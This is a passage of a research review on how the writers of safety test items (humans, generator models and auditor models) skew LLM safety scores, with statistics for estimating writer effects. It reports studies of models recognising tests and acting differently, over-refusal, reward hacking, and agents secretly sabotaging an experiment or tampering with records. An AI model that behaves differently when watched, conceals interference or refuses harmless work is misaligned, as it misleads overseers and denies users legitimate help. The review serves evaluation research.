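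But Golchin and Wetter changed other features of the requests along with the wording, and their main results don't separate the effects. Their judge also received a description of the original harmful aim and checked each response against it, while the tested models had to infer the aim from the rewritten request. If the rewriting made the aim harder to see, some failures occurred because a model couldn't infer a hidden purpose, which is a real weakness but a different one from depending on alarming words.

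The drop in refusals is probably real, for two reasons. A response to a rewritten request counted as a failure only if it was both harmful and usable in practice, whereas a response to an original request only had to be harmful. The judge's safety verdicts also agreed with the majority of three human experts on 90 of 100 responses. However, it is unknown how much of the drop comes from wording alone. A stricter experiment would change one feature at a time. It would also put harmless requests through the same process, to find out whether the process itself affects how often models refuse.

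A model that reacts to words can also make the opposite error, over-refusal, in which it turns down a harmless request because it contains an alarming word. For example, it might refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program. The abuse classifier that Wiegand and colleagues trained made a similar mistake with harmless tweets about football.

XSTest (2024) tests for over-refusal with harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and includes harmful prompts for contrast. FalseReject (2025) is a resource for reducing over-refusal. Golchin and Wetter cite FalseReject when they describe Claude Sonnet 3.7 as known for refusing too much. Yet that model's refusals also fell once the alarming wording was removed, so a model can be too strict with some requests and too lenient with others.

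An invented example shows why a test needs several kinds of request. Model A reacts mainly to the wording of a request, and model B reacts mainly to its aim. The table gives the share of requests that each model refuses.

| Request | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful aim, alarming wording | 98% | 95% |
| Harmful aim, plain wording | 40% | 90% |
| Harmless aim, alarming wording | 45% | 5% |
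| Harmless aim, plain wording | 2% | 2% |

Model A scores higher on a test that uses only the requests in the top row. If c is the share of harmful requests with alarming wording, model A refuses 40 + 58c percent of the harmful requests and model B refuses 90 + 5c percent. They tie when c = 50/53, or about 94%, so model A leads only if the writers use alarming wording in more than that share of harmful requests. An over-refusal test adds the third row, which makes model A's dependence on wording obvious.

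### Telling a test from ordinary use

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Researchers usually measure it by showing the model a transcript and asking which of the two it comes from.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 models could classify 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The models' AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect classification. The newest model from each of three companies did better than that company's older ones, so models released since may do better still.

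The models were prompted to think about whether they were being tested, so Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper bound on how often a model would notice a test unprompted. The figures also don't isolate the effect of the writers' style. Many of the test transcripts were short questions and answers, while the real ones included many coding sessions, so a model could tell them apart by subject matter alone.

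Measurements of how well models recognise tests also depend on who wrote the transcripts. In a separate experiment, six models classified real-use transcripts in which one of the six had written the assistant's replies. Which model wrote the replies explained 11.25% of the variation in ratings. All six rated transcripts by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. Li and colleagues found that the style of the replies contributed more to this than the users' tasks, and that the choice of transcripts could change which model seemed best at spotting tests.

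*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that models told they are dealing with real users still put the probability of a test at 15% to 55%, and attributes this to linguistic patterns in the prompts. But the probability was as high or higher with no instruction, so some models may expect a test by default, whatever the prompt's style.

### Style, format and memory

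A model can recognise that an item is part of a test from the item's style or format, or because it remembers the item. Each kind of recognition should be preventable by a different change to the item.

| Possible cue | Example | Change that should remove the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Style | A formal tone | New wording in the same layout |
| Format | Lettered answer options | The same content as free text |
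| Memorisation | A published item in the training data | A new item in the same style and format |

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the effects of format and style in one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. She trained linear probes, the kind of classifier Fomin used, to distinguish standard test questions from the opening messages of real chats. She then applied them to test items in an informal format and to real messages rewritten as test questions. She trained a second set of probes on all four kinds of prompt. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as a test.

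| Prompt | Probe trained on two kinds | Probe trained on all four |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions in their usual format | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Opening lines from a dialogue test | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Real messages | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Real messages in a test format | 94.5 | 7.2 |

The first probe had clearly learned to detect the format. Rewriting the real messages in an academic tone, without changing their layout, had almost no effect, which is evidence against style as the explanation.

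The second probe did much better, and Devbunova takes this as evidence that a probe can learn the difference between testing and real use. But all the informal test items came from a single dialogue dataset. The probe may have learned to recognise that dataset, as Fomin's classifier learned to recognise the sources of its malicious prompts.

Neither probe classified any request from AdvBench or HarmBench as a test. This is some evidence that a model like this one refuses such requests because they sound harmful, not because they sound like a test. But Devbunova notes that in an earlier study by Nguyen and colleagues, probes did classify safety tests as tests. What a probe detects seems to depend heavily on the examples used to train it.

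Asking models directly gives similar results. Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, questioned 37 models with publicly available weights. The best reached an AUC of 0.714 on ordinary transcripts, but no model exceeded 0.622 on Devbunova's four kinds of prompt. Two models that had scored 0.64 and 0.68 on the ordinary transcripts fell to about 0.5, the level of guessing, apparently because they had been recognising the format.

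Larger models seem to rely on a wider range of cues. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six small models to explain their classifications and used another language model to sort the explanations. For models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, over 90% of the reasons concerned format or artificial details such as mock websites. For the largest models, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, about 60% did, and about 35% involved remembering known tests or reasoning about a prompt's purpose.

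Because such explanations can be unreliable, Singh and Chaudhary also estimated how much each token (a word or part of a word) influenced the classification. The most influential 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the total influence in Phi-3 Mini but 45% in the larger Phi-3 Medium. They also replaced typical test phrases with more natural ones in prompts that the models had confidently classified as tests. This changed the classification for 48% of the prompts on average, so more natural wording can stop a small model from recognising a test, but only some of the time.

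*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that, in tests of agents, models' awareness of being tested depends more on whether the task is plausible than on how realistic the scenario is. If so, the task may matter more than the wording, and natural wording won't be enough to stop models from recognising an implausible task as a test.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model that recognises a test may not behave differently in it. Nayan and colleagues looked for a change by adding different statements to HarmBench requests and measuring how often 35 models complied.

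| Added statement | Average compliance |
|---|---|
| None | 18.0% |
| A grader will assess the response | 13.2% |
| The situation is real | 12.2% |

Models became more cautious when the prompt mentioned a grader, as one would expect if they behave better in tests. But describing the situation as real made them slightly more cautious than mentioning a grader did, so belief in a test can't explain both increases in caution. Any statement that stresses the consequences of a response may have a similar effect.

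Steering avoids this problem because it leaves the prompt unchanged. Researchers find a pattern of internal activity associated with tests, then strengthen or weaken it while the model responds. Nayan and colleagues found that steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards "test" made harmful requests succeed more often, and steering it towards "real use" had the opposite effect. The success rate shifted by up to 7.5 percentage points, while random patterns of the same strength had no such effect.

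The effect was the opposite in Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment from that model's system card, its developer's safety report. Weakening features linked to fake or suspicious content made the model mention tests less and misbehave more. Abdelnabi and Salem, in *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, also found that the effect of steering on safety differs between models.

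One possible reason is that models distinguish between kinds of test. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examined the written reasoning of Qwen3-32B and found that compliance was 24 to 46 points higher when the model treated a prompt as a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it treated the prompt as a test of its limits. A model could therefore look less safe if harmful requests are written like exam questions, and safer if they are written like typical safety tests.

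Studies disagree on whether a model's remarks about being tested, made in its written reasoning, influence its behaviour. Bharadwaj summarises work by the company Goodfire and the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that such remarks inflate measured safety in open-weight models. Jonnalagadda (2026) reports that Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff inserted and removed such remarks and saw only a limited effect on behaviour. Both findings could be true, because a model may still recognise a test after the remark is deleted.

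Test-like wording matters most for comparisons between models when it affects them in opposite directions. If it makes one model more cautious and another less cautious, the effect of who wrote the items differs by model (a model-by-writer interaction), and the models' ranking can change.

### Published prompts

Once a test item is public, a model may also have seen it in training. In *Published Safety Prompts May Create Evaluation Blind Spots*, a study from the Aithos Foundation, Henselmans and Libert (2026) looked for signs of this using a single scenario that puts a model under pressure to commit insider trading. Scheurer and colleagues first released the prompt in November 2023. Henselmans and Libert compared it with 200 variants with the same meaning: 50 much shorter, 50 slightly shorter, 50 slightly longer and 50 much longer. They ran each prompt 100 times on every model and counted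 how often the model went along with the illegal trade.

*Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data*, Aithos's longer account, gives these results for four of the models:

| Model | Published prompt | Variants |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% at every length |
| Llama 2 | Similar to variants of the same length | More violations as length increases |
| Qwen 3 | About 31% | Similar at nearby lengths, close to zero when much shorter or longer |
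| Llama 3.3 | Over 85% | Close to zero when much shorter, high and erratic otherwise |

The published wording made two newer models look worse, although the usual concern about memorisation is that it could make a model look too safe. A tester using only that prompt would conclude that Llama 3.3 almost always commits insider trading, while one using only the much shorter variants would conclude that it almost never does.

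Aithos suggests that exposure to the published prompt in training created these blind spots. Qwen 3's results are weak evidence for this, because it did about as badly on new prompts of similar length, which it can't have memorised word for word. Llama 3.3's results fit the explanation better, since its violation rate was highest and steadiest on the exact published text. But even for Llama 3.3, length and level of detail seem to account for much of the pattern.

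Claude Haiku 3's violations also peaked around the published prompt, although its training data should predate the prompt's release. Aithos proposes that the original combination of length, structure and framing happens to be especially effective at producing the violation. This could easily result from how researchers choose examples. If they publish a prompt because it makes a model misbehave, most rewrites will be less effective, whether or not the model has seen the original.

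The study can't distinguish between these explanations because it used only one scenario and had no control over the models' training. A more direct test would be to train two copies of an open model, one with the published prompt in its training data and one without, and compare their responses to that prompt and its variants.

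## Test items written by language models

Testers who want items that aren't in any model's training data have to keep producing new ones, and a language model can write them cheaply. By one 2024 estimate, 45% of the tests in SafetyPrompts, a database of safety tests, contained items written by models. Researchers call a model that writes test items a generator. Like any other writer, a generator tends to repeat certain topics and phrases, and it may write most of a test on its own.

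### From description to finished items

A model usually writes a test in five steps:

1. Researchers describe the behaviour they want to test, such as seeking more power than a task requires.
2. They add a few example items.
3. The model writes new items in the same form.
4. The same model or another one labels each item, for instance by marking which answer shows the behaviour.
5. Researchers, crowdworkers or a further model remove items that are irrelevant, faulty or repeated.

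People control the description and examples in the prompt, and the model generates the situations and wording of the test items. Its items may stay close to the examples, as Vicuna's probably did when it expanded AdvBench from 50 requests. Researchers can counter this by varying the instructions, for example by asking for moral dilemmas in one batch and everyday situations in the next.

Anthropic's *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), an early large-scale case, describes 154 datasets. The simplest consist of yes-or-no questions that a model wrote on request. The most complex consist of sentences that test for gender bias, produced through several stages of generation and filtering. Crowdworkers rated the items as highly relevant and agreed with 90% to 100% of the labels, sometimes more often than with those of comparable human-written datasets. Using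 these items, Anthropic found that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's opinions back and to express a desire for resources.

The crowdworkers' ratings are good evidence that individual items made sense. But a rater who looks at one item at a time can't tell whether the whole set covers the same material as another writer's set, or whether a model would get the same score on both.

### Human-written and model-written items on 16 topics

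One part of Anthropic's release allows a direct comparison of human-written and model-written questions. It has about 24,500 multiple-choice questions in 16 categories, such as the desire for wealth and the willingness to cooperate with other AI systems. People wrote roughly a third of the questions, and Claude-0.5, an internal Anthropic model from 2022, wrote the rest. One question asks the model being tested whether it will ever be advanced enough to check its own code without human help, and in the power-seeking answer it offers to start today.

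In 2024, researchers gave two models both the human-written and the model-written question sets. If the sets measured the same thing equally well, a model should choose the answer that shows the behaviour about equally often in each. The average gap was 14 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Claude 3 Haiku, and the difference was statistically significant in 14 of the 16 categories. The significance test used four runs of the same questions, so it accounts for randomness in the models' answers but not for chance differences in which questions the writers produced. With about 500 human-written questions per category, those chance differences could explain a gap of a few points but not one of 20 or more.

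Claude 3 Haiku's power-seeking result was the most extreme, at 25% on the human-written items and 88% on the model-written ones. The 88% may be wrong, because the researchers also found that the power-seeking and wealth-seeking categories had inverted answer keys, which marked the wrong option as the one showing the behaviour. They don't make clear whether they corrected the keys before calculating the figure. If they didn't, Claude 3 Haiku gave the power-seeking answer to about 12% of the model-written items, 13 points lower than its rate on the human-written ones.

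The broader finding doesn't depend on this category. Correcting its inverted answer key would lower Claude 3 Haiku's average gap only from 23 points to about 20. The model also had a gap of more than 40 points on willingness to cooperate with other versions of itself, a category where the researchers did not report an inverted key.

The two sets differed in more than who wrote them. The human-written questions had a uniform layout and sometimes offered as many as eight answers, while the model-written ones had varied headings and always offered two. A model that picked answers at random would choose the power-seeking one half the time with two options and usually less often with more. Some model-written items gave the answer away with a note such as "(CORRECT)" or "DON'T PICK THIS". Others had no question, and a few appeared more than ten times.

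### Topic, style and quality

To find out what caused the gap, the researchers had a newer model write the items again from the original descriptions and examples. The gap shrank to 2 or 3 points, but only after they had extracted the main topics of the human-written questions and told the model to write about those. The topics included the US presidency, supervising other people and the appeal of being powerful.

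Under a heading such as "power-seeking", a writer can ask about running a country or about checking code, and a model may express interest in one but not the other. The experiment suggests that this choice of topic accounts for a good part of the gap. It doesn't show how large a part, because the new items also had a cleaner layout and fewer errors, and the researchers don't report the gap for the newer model without the topics.

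Style seems to have mattered less. A simple classifier could tell the original human-written and model-written power-seeking items apart with 99% accuracy. After the rewrite, its accuracy was still 70%, although the tested models now answered both sets almost alike on average. A recognisable style therefore need not change the average score, but it could still raise scores on some items and lower them on others, which would not show in the average.

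The gap between scores on the human-written and generated items is not necessarily the generator's error. Nobody chose the human writers' topics as a representative sample of power-seeking, and questions about the presidency are a fairly specific way to test for it. Making a generator copy those topics brings the two scores together without making either more valid. The researchers left the topics out of their final datasets to keep the questions more varied.

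GPT-4o mini also graded every item from 1 to 10. The model-written items averaged 8.1, the examples by Anthropic's researchers 7.5, and the other human-written items 7.2. The grading instructions favoured questions that offer the model a concrete action over questions that ask for its opinion, and a language model may prefer text written by another one. The grades therefore don't establish that the model wrote better items, but they don't support the assumption that people did either.

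The researchers also checked for items that can't distinguish between models. They asked GPT-4o mini to give the most power-seeking answer it could, and then the least. If the answer doesn't change, the item may be confusing or mislabeled, or the model may refuse to answer it. Many questions about self-awareness failed this check. The option meant to show a lack of self-awareness often required the model to pose as a human, such as by claiming to love spicy food, and GPT-4o mini wouldn't choose it even when asked to.

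### Models that do better on their own tests

A different problem arises when the generator is also one of the models under test. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, define self-bias as the extra advantage that a model has on a test it wrote. They first correct for difficulty by dividing the model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of reference models on the same test:

relative performance = model's accuracy / average accuracy of the reference models

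self-bias = relative performance on the model's own test − relative performance on a human-written test

In an invented example, a model answers 80% of its own questions correctly and the reference models average 64% on them, so its relative performance is 1.25. On a human-written test, the model scores 69% and the reference models average 60%, so its relative performance is 1.15. The self-bias is the difference, 0.10, because the model's lead over the average is 25% on its own questions and 15% on the human-written test.

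Across seven models, Yuan and colleagues found an average self-bias of 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. They then looked for its sources by letting the model supply only one part of the test at a time. When they tested the choice of questions, OpenAI's o3-mini reworded and labelled the questions in place of people.

| Source of self-bias | What the tested model supplies | Mathematics | Language understanding |
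|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | The answer key to human-written questions | 0.0921 | 0.0545 |
| Choice of questions | The questions, which o3-mini rewords and labels | 0.0247 | 0.0077 |
| Style | New wording for human-written questions | 0.0205 | 0.0061 |
| Complete test | Questions, wording and answer key | 0.1032 | 0.0575 |

Most of the self-bias comes from wrong labels. A model that makes a mistake in the answer key is likely to make the same mistake when it takes the test, and the mistake is then scored as correct. The three parts add up to more than the total, so they must overlap.

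A typical harmful request has no answer key, so many safety tests would lack this largest source of self-bias. The other two sources add up to about 0.045 in mathematics and 0.014 in language understanding. These figures may not carry over to safety, but they suggest that a model gains much less from writing the questions than from deciding which answers are right. In a safety test, judging the responses is the closest equivalent to writing the answer key.

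The human-written tests that serve as the baseline have faults too. Some models did worse than expected on nearly every generated test, whichever model wrote it. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the models having seen the human-written tests in training, which would have inflated their scores on those tests.

### Writing the items and judging the answers

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, separated the effect of writing the items from the effect of judging the answers. Their main task was translation, not safety. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote texts in languages with little training data, including Bemba and Aymara. All three then translated every text into English.

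They ranked the three translations of each text from 1 (best) to 3. A model's self-bias was its average rank on its own test minus its average rank on the other two models' tests. A negative number means the model ranked better on its own test. The table gives averages over four languages.

| Arrangement | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes the texts, independent software scores | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
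| People write the texts, model judges | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
| Model writes the texts and judges | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

Each model ranked itself first when it both wrote the texts and judged the translations. All three models favoured themselves more in this arrangement than when they only wrote the texts, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound. However, Gemini and GPT-4.1 favoured themselves most when they only judged translations, which fits this conclusion less well. Humans wrote the texts for that test, so its results aren't strictly comparable with the others. For all three models, though, judging alone produced a larger bias than writing alone.

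The writing bias seems to come partly from repetition. In Bemba and Aymara, each model's texts resembled one another more than they resembled the other models' texts, even when the topics differed. About 22% of Gemini's texts contained repetitive loops, including one that repeated the same Aymara word dozens of times. Gemini was somewhat more likely than the other models to leave such loops out of its translations, which raised its score on its own texts. Claude's texts had no loops, so its smaller writing bias must have another cause.

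A generator may also avoid items it can't answer. When the models had to supply a reference translation with each text, the texts became easier to translate. The error score for Gemini's Bemba texts fell from 8.5 to 2.7, while GPT-4.1's and Claude's texts changed much less. Testers who ask a generator for an answer along with each question may therefore get an easier test without noticing.

To reduce self-bias, Xu and colleagues had each model write 200 texts and kept the 50 that were least alike. With 50 texts chosen at random, self-bias from writing alone was −0.207 for Gemini, −0.240 for GPT-4.1 and −0.053 for Claude. With the varied texts, it was −0.170, −0.195 and +0.045. The method helped, but Gemini and GPT-4.1 kept about four fifths of their bias. When the models also judged the translations, selecting varied texts made hardly any difference for GPT-4.1 or Claude, because varied items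 don't correct a judge's bias toward its own output.

Many safety tests are in English, so the language of the prompts affects how far these results apply to them. When Xu and colleagues repeated the experiment with general chat prompts in English and Korean, self-bias was close to zero for Gemini and Claude. GPT-4.1's was about −0.2 in both languages, much the same as with Bemba prompts. The risk therefore looks smaller in languages that models know well, though GPT-4.1's results show that it doesn't always disappear. Neither team measured whether a model looks safer on harmful requests that it wrote itself.

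Rankings were steadier when the generator wasn't among the models being ranked. All three generators produced the same ranking of the open models Gemma 3, Mistral Large and Qwen3 on translation from Bemba. The differences between those models were fairly large, and the rankings might have varied if the models had performed more similarly.

Yuan and colleagues had several generators reword each other's questions and check each other's answer keys. In mathematics, this lowered self-bias only from 0.121 to 0.100. Pooling the generators' questions into one test reduced it to 0.022, because most of the questions each model faced were then written by other models. Giving more weight to generators whose results agreed with the pooled test lowered it to 0.014.

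That last step could do harm in a safety test. If one generator finds a weakness the others miss, its results will disagree with theirs, and the method would give that generator less weight because of that disagreement.

### Who writes an automated audit

In an automated audit, an auditor model writes the test during its conversation with the target, as in Gautam and colleagues' experiments. Petri and Bloom, two widely used tools for such audits, both originally from Anthropic, differ in how they divide the writing.

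| | Petri | Bloom |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To explore many behaviours | To measure one behaviour |
| Written by people | A short text, called a seed, for each scenario | A description of the behaviour and, optionally, example conversations |
| Written by a model | The user's character and messages, the target's standing instructions, and the output of simulated tools | The scenarios, and then everything that the auditor writes in Petri |

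*Inspect Petri*, Meridian Labs' documentation for the current version, lists more than 170 built-in seeds. The tester chooses which models act as auditor, target and judge. The auditor develops a one-paragraph seed into a conversation of up to 30 turns, and it can go back and try another approach if the target resists. By default the auditor makes up new details in each run, so two targets given the same seed face different conversations.

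These tools influence decisions about real products. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute has used it to test whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic has since handed the tool to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that people will see its results as neutral, but the results still depend on who writes the seeds and which model expands them.

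### The people who write the seeds

According to *Petri 2.0* (2026), Anthropic's researchers develop seeds by collecting ideas from real incidents, other research and discussions with colleagues, then trying out drafts on a few models. They suggest including older models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which misbehaves more readily and so helps show whether a seed can bring out the behaviour at all. Testing drafts this way makes the final collection more likely to contain situations in which those particular models fail.

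The choice of seeds also affects the absolute scores. If more seeds offer an opportunity to deceive, every model's average for deception will probably rise. Anthropic therefore calls the absolute values "largely arbitrary" and recommends using the scores to compare models. The choice of writer could still distort that comparison if its effect differs between models.

For *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) wrote scenarios, ran them in Petri and revised them until some model misbehaved in an interesting way. In one scenario, an AI agent works on an experiment it has objected to, and it has the means to interfere. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and concealed it in 11 of them. The researchers had developed this scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They warn that a low rate for another model may only mean that they didn't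 find the version of the scenario that would have made it fail.

However, a model doesn't always do worse than other models on a scenario developed against it. Lynch and colleagues developed another scenario, about a company founder who wants to hide a payment, largely against Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 4.5 tampered with the company's records in 2 of 20 runs, while DeepSeek V4, which they don't name among the models used for development, did so in all 20.

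Some changes to the writing have little effect on the scores. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic's researchers rewrote existing seeds to make them more realistic and added a classifier that sends implausible messages back to the auditor for rewriting. Together, these changes produced a median drop of 47% in signs that Claude models had recognised a test, but most models misbehaved about as often as before. The main exception was that models took fewer drastic actions nobody had asked for, apparently because the opportunities to do so were less obvious and some models missed them.

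In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) found a similar result for reward hacking, in which a model meets the letter of a task but not its purpose. When they gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code, a measure of how hard the audits were to tell from real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, with no significant change in how often the audited models cheated.

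### The model that expands them

Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) tested how much the choice of model matters in *Bloom*, which leaves more of the writing to the model. Four models each wrote 100 scenarios from the same definition of political bias. All four covered a similar range of topics, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4 mostly asked for opinions, while GPT-5 and Kimi K2 mostly asked about policy. Grok 4's questions leaned towards the Democrats more often than the others' did, Kimi K2's leaned towards conservatives, and GPT-5's were almost all neutral. Comparing the tests by topic alone would have missed these differences. The experiment compared only the questions, so it doesn't show how much a model's score for political bias would have changed depending on which model wrote them.

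Gupta and colleagues did measure scores in a second experiment. They instructed a Claude model to show a known quirk, such as growing steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation, and compared it with the same model without the instruction. Four auditors ran the same scenarios on both versions. The versions differed in enthusiasm by about six points on a ten-point scale with most of the auditors but by only one point with GPT-5, so a tester who relied on GPT-5 would have concluded that the quirk barely existed.

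Claude Opus 4.1 was best at bringing out the three quirks tested. It had also written the scenarios, which may have suited the way it conducts a conversation. Gupta and colleagues have the impression that GPT-5 is better at simulating technical settings such as coding, so the best auditor probably depends on the behaviour being tested.

The results in *BLOOM-WILT* (2026) are much more stable. Two models took turns writing Bloom's scenarios and judging whether a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, encouraged self-harm. The table shows how much of this behaviour the judge found.

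| Scenario writer | Judged by Gemma 4 | Judged by Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 99.5% | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.7% | 89.6% |

Changing the writer lowered the result by 2 to 6 points, and changing the judge lowered it by 4 to 8. But the experiment used a technique that pushes the target towards the behaviour, and results this close to 100% leave little room for the writer to affect them. The experiment also tested only one target, so it can't show whether changing the writer would change a ranking.

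The auditor's skill affects which models a test can tell apart. When Gautam and colleagues added a stronger model as both auditor and judge, the auditor's partial eta-squared rose from 0.28 to 0.39 and the judge's fell from 0.25 to 0.18. The stronger auditor lowered the scores of safe and unsafe targets alike, and the differences among the safe ones nearly vanished. An auditor that is too weak doesn't put the targets under enough pressure to reveal their faults. Gautam and colleagues recommend matching the auditor's ability to the models under test.

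*Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that the same auditor can produce different results when given different material. The study paired two auditors, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, with two targets, Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Its statistical analysis treats each pair separately because the auditor and target create the conversation together and either can change its course. This allows for the possibility that the writer's effect on the results depends on which model is being tested. In one of the four pairs, Grok 4.5 audits itself, so self-bias could appear.

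### Rankings under different auditors

Gupta and colleagues tested how stable Bloom's rankings are when its settings change, but they did not vary the generating model. They ranked four Claude models by how much each favoured itself when judging between options, and measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which is 0 when the rankings show no agreement and 1 when they are identical. W was 0.66 when they changed the number of example conversations, 0.63 for conversation length, and 0.38 for how much the auditor reasoned before acting.

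With only four models, an agreement of 0.38 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased under nearly all settings, while the order of the other three varied. If the order can change when the same auditor uses more reasoning, a different auditor might well change it too. Bloom's larger published comparison, of 16 models on four behaviours, used Claude Opus 4.1 to write, conduct and judge every conversation.

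For Petri 2.0, Anthropic used two auditors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1. Each ran all 181 seeds on every target, giving 362 conversations per target, and three judges scored each conversation. The published results average over both auditors. The two models that did best, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, come from the same two companies as the auditors. Claude Opus 4.5 was also one of the judges.

Self-bias could produce this pattern, but so could the two companies making the safest models. Averaging over two auditors limits how much either can favour its own company's models, but the average may still favour both companies over their competitors. Every target faced both auditors on the same seeds, so Anthropic could rank the targets separately for each auditor using the conversations it already has. If Claude models did better with the Claude auditor and GPT models with the GPT auditor, relative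 to the other targets, that would point to self-bias. If the two rankings agreed, self-bias would be less likely, although a third auditor from another company would be a stronger check.

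## Estimating how much of a score comes from the writers

If two auditors rank the same models differently, the choice of writer matters, but this doesn't show how much of a score depends on writers in general. To estimate that, statisticians treat each result as a sum of separate effects and measure how much each effect varies. They need a record of who wrote each item and results for several models on the same items.

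### A result as a sum of effects

Let a result be 1 if a model fails an item and 0 if it passes. For model m on item i by writer w, the sum is

result = μ + M(m) + W(w) + I(i) + MW(m, w) + e(m, i)

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| μ | The average failure rate over all models and writers |
| M | How much more often this model fails than the average model |
| W | How much harder this writer's items are than average, for all models |
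| I | How much harder this item is than the same writer's other items, for all models |
| MW | The model-by-writer interaction: how much worse this model does on this writer's items than M and W predict |
| e | The residual, which includes chance and the way one model reacts to one item |

A model's score is the average of its results. When models A and B answer the same items, the difference between their scores is

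M(A) − M(B) + average of [MW(A, w) − MW(B, w)] + average of [e(A, i) − e(B, i)]

The terms μ, W and I cancel because they are the same for both models. The interaction stays because each model has its own value for each writer. Adding items from the same writers makes the average residual smaller but doesn't reduce the interaction, which can be averaged out only by adding writers.

The two-model example near the beginning shows an interaction between model and writer. Model A failed 5% of writer 1's items and 30% of writer 2's, while model B failed 15% and 16%. The overall average is 16.5%. Model A's average is 1 point above that and model B's is 1 point below, and the average for writer 1's items is 6.5 points below. If these differences simply added together, model A would fail 11% of writer 1's items (16.5 + 1 − 6.5). It fails 5%, so the interaction is −6 points. For model B on the same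 items, it is +6 points.

On writer 1's items alone, the 6.5 points cancel and model A leads by 10 points. That lead combines a 2-point difference between the models in B's favour with a 12-point interaction in A's favour. A tester with only writer 1's items would attribute all 10 points to the models. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) describes the same mistake in studies of prompts, where chance variation between responses looks like an effect of the prompt if researchers collect only one response per prompt.

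Whether there is an interaction between writer and model can depend on the scale. Suppose one model fails 2% of an easy writer's items and 10% of a hard writer's, and another fails 4% and 20%. In percentage points there is an interaction, because the gap between the models grows from 2 points to 10. In ratios there is none, because the second model fails twice as often on both sets. The models rank the same on both sets. Feffer and colleagues estimated their variances in log-odds, which behave much like ratios when failures are rare. Ganguli and colleagues' mixed model had a term for the writer but none for the interaction.

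### Test materials as a sample

In 1973, the psychologist Clark argued that researchers who want to draw conclusions about language must treat their test words as a sample, just as they treat the people they test. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024), which applies this argument to claims about GPT-4, describes a thought experiment that Clark took from Coleman. One experimenter wants to show that people do better on nouns than on verbs, and another wants to show the opposite. Each picks some nouns and verbs at random and tests people on them.

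One experimenter may happen to draw easy nouns and the other easy verbs. With enough participants, both will get statistically significant but opposite results, and they can't both be right about nouns and verbs in general. More participants would only make each experimenter more certain about the words on their own list. Similarly, adding items by the same few writers to a safety test makes the result more precise for those writers but is little help in estimating it for others.

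The choice of writers adds uncertainty only when a claim covers requests that other people might write. "The model fails 10% of requests for help with fraud" is such a claim, so the writers count as a sample. They add no uncertainty to "The model failed 10% of these 1,000 items," which describes a fixed set.

### How many independent items a test is worth

Items by the same writer tend to produce similar results. The intraclass correlation, r, measures how strong this tendency is:

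r = variance between writers / (variance between writers + variance within writers)

If r is 0, results on two items by the same writer are no more alike than results on two items by different writers. If r is 1, a model either passes all of a writer's items or fails all of them. For a single model's score, the variance between writers includes both W and MW.

With n items from each writer, the variance of the score is larger than it would be with independent items. The factor by which it grows is called the design effect:

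design effect = 1 + (n − 1)r

Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the number of independent items that would be equally informative. The table assumes an r of 0.05, 1,000 items split equally among the writers, and a failure rate of 10%. The last column is 1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / independent items), in percentage points.

| Writers | Items from each | Design effect | Equivalent independent items | 95% margin of error |
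|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 10.95 | 91 | ±6.2 |
| 20 | 50 | 3.45 | 290 | ±3.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.45 | 690 | ±2.2 |
| Ignored | – | 1 | 1,000 | ±1.9 |

Accounting for differences between the five writers gives a failure rate between about 4% and 16%. A tester who ignored those differences would report too narrow a range, about 8% to 12%.

Even an r of 0.05 implies sizeable differences between writers. At a failure rate of 10%, the total variance of a single result is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Five per cent of that is 0.0045, and its square root is 0.067, so the failure rate on one writer's items typically differs from the average by 6.7 percentage points.

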